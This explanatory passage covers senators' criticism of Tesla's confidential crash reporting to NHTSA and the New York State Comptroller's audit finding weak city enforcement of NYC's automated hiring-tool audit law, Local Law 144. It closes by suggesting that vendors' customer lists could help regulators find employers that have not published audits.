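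According to the letter, Tesla is also the only company that regularly removes the details of its crashes from the public reports by claiming they are confidential business information. The senators think NHTSA has the authority to reject such claims but isn't using it against Tesla. They were arguing for stricter rules and relied partly on a Reuters investigation, so the letter is not a neutral assessment. But NHTSA confirms their point about the missing mileage, since it warns that it has not adjusted the crash data for how much the vehicles drive.

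### A hiring law that few people checked

Since its law on automated hiring tools took effect in July 2023, New York City has been able to fine employers that break the law's rules, including those on documentation. An employer that uses such a tool must have an independent party audit it for bias every year, publish the results and notify candidates, as DCI Consulting explains in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

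In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's consumer and worker protection agency enforced the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the agency's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that among 32 companies, the agency found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found 17 potential cases it had missed. Some of the 17 may not be real violations, but the difference suggests that the result depended heavily on who read the documents and how closely.

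The agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not publish an audit, according to the Comptroller's summary, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. An employer with no published audit may be breaking the law or may not use such a tool, and its website doesn't show which is true. Candidates often don't know that software has screened them, so their complaints cannot easily make up for this missing information.

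Linked records could help with this. The company that sells a hiring tool knows who its customers are. If the agency could query that list, it could start with the customers that had published no audit. The agency has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It would still need legal authority to obtain the customer lists, and enough staff to contact the employers and impose the fines.
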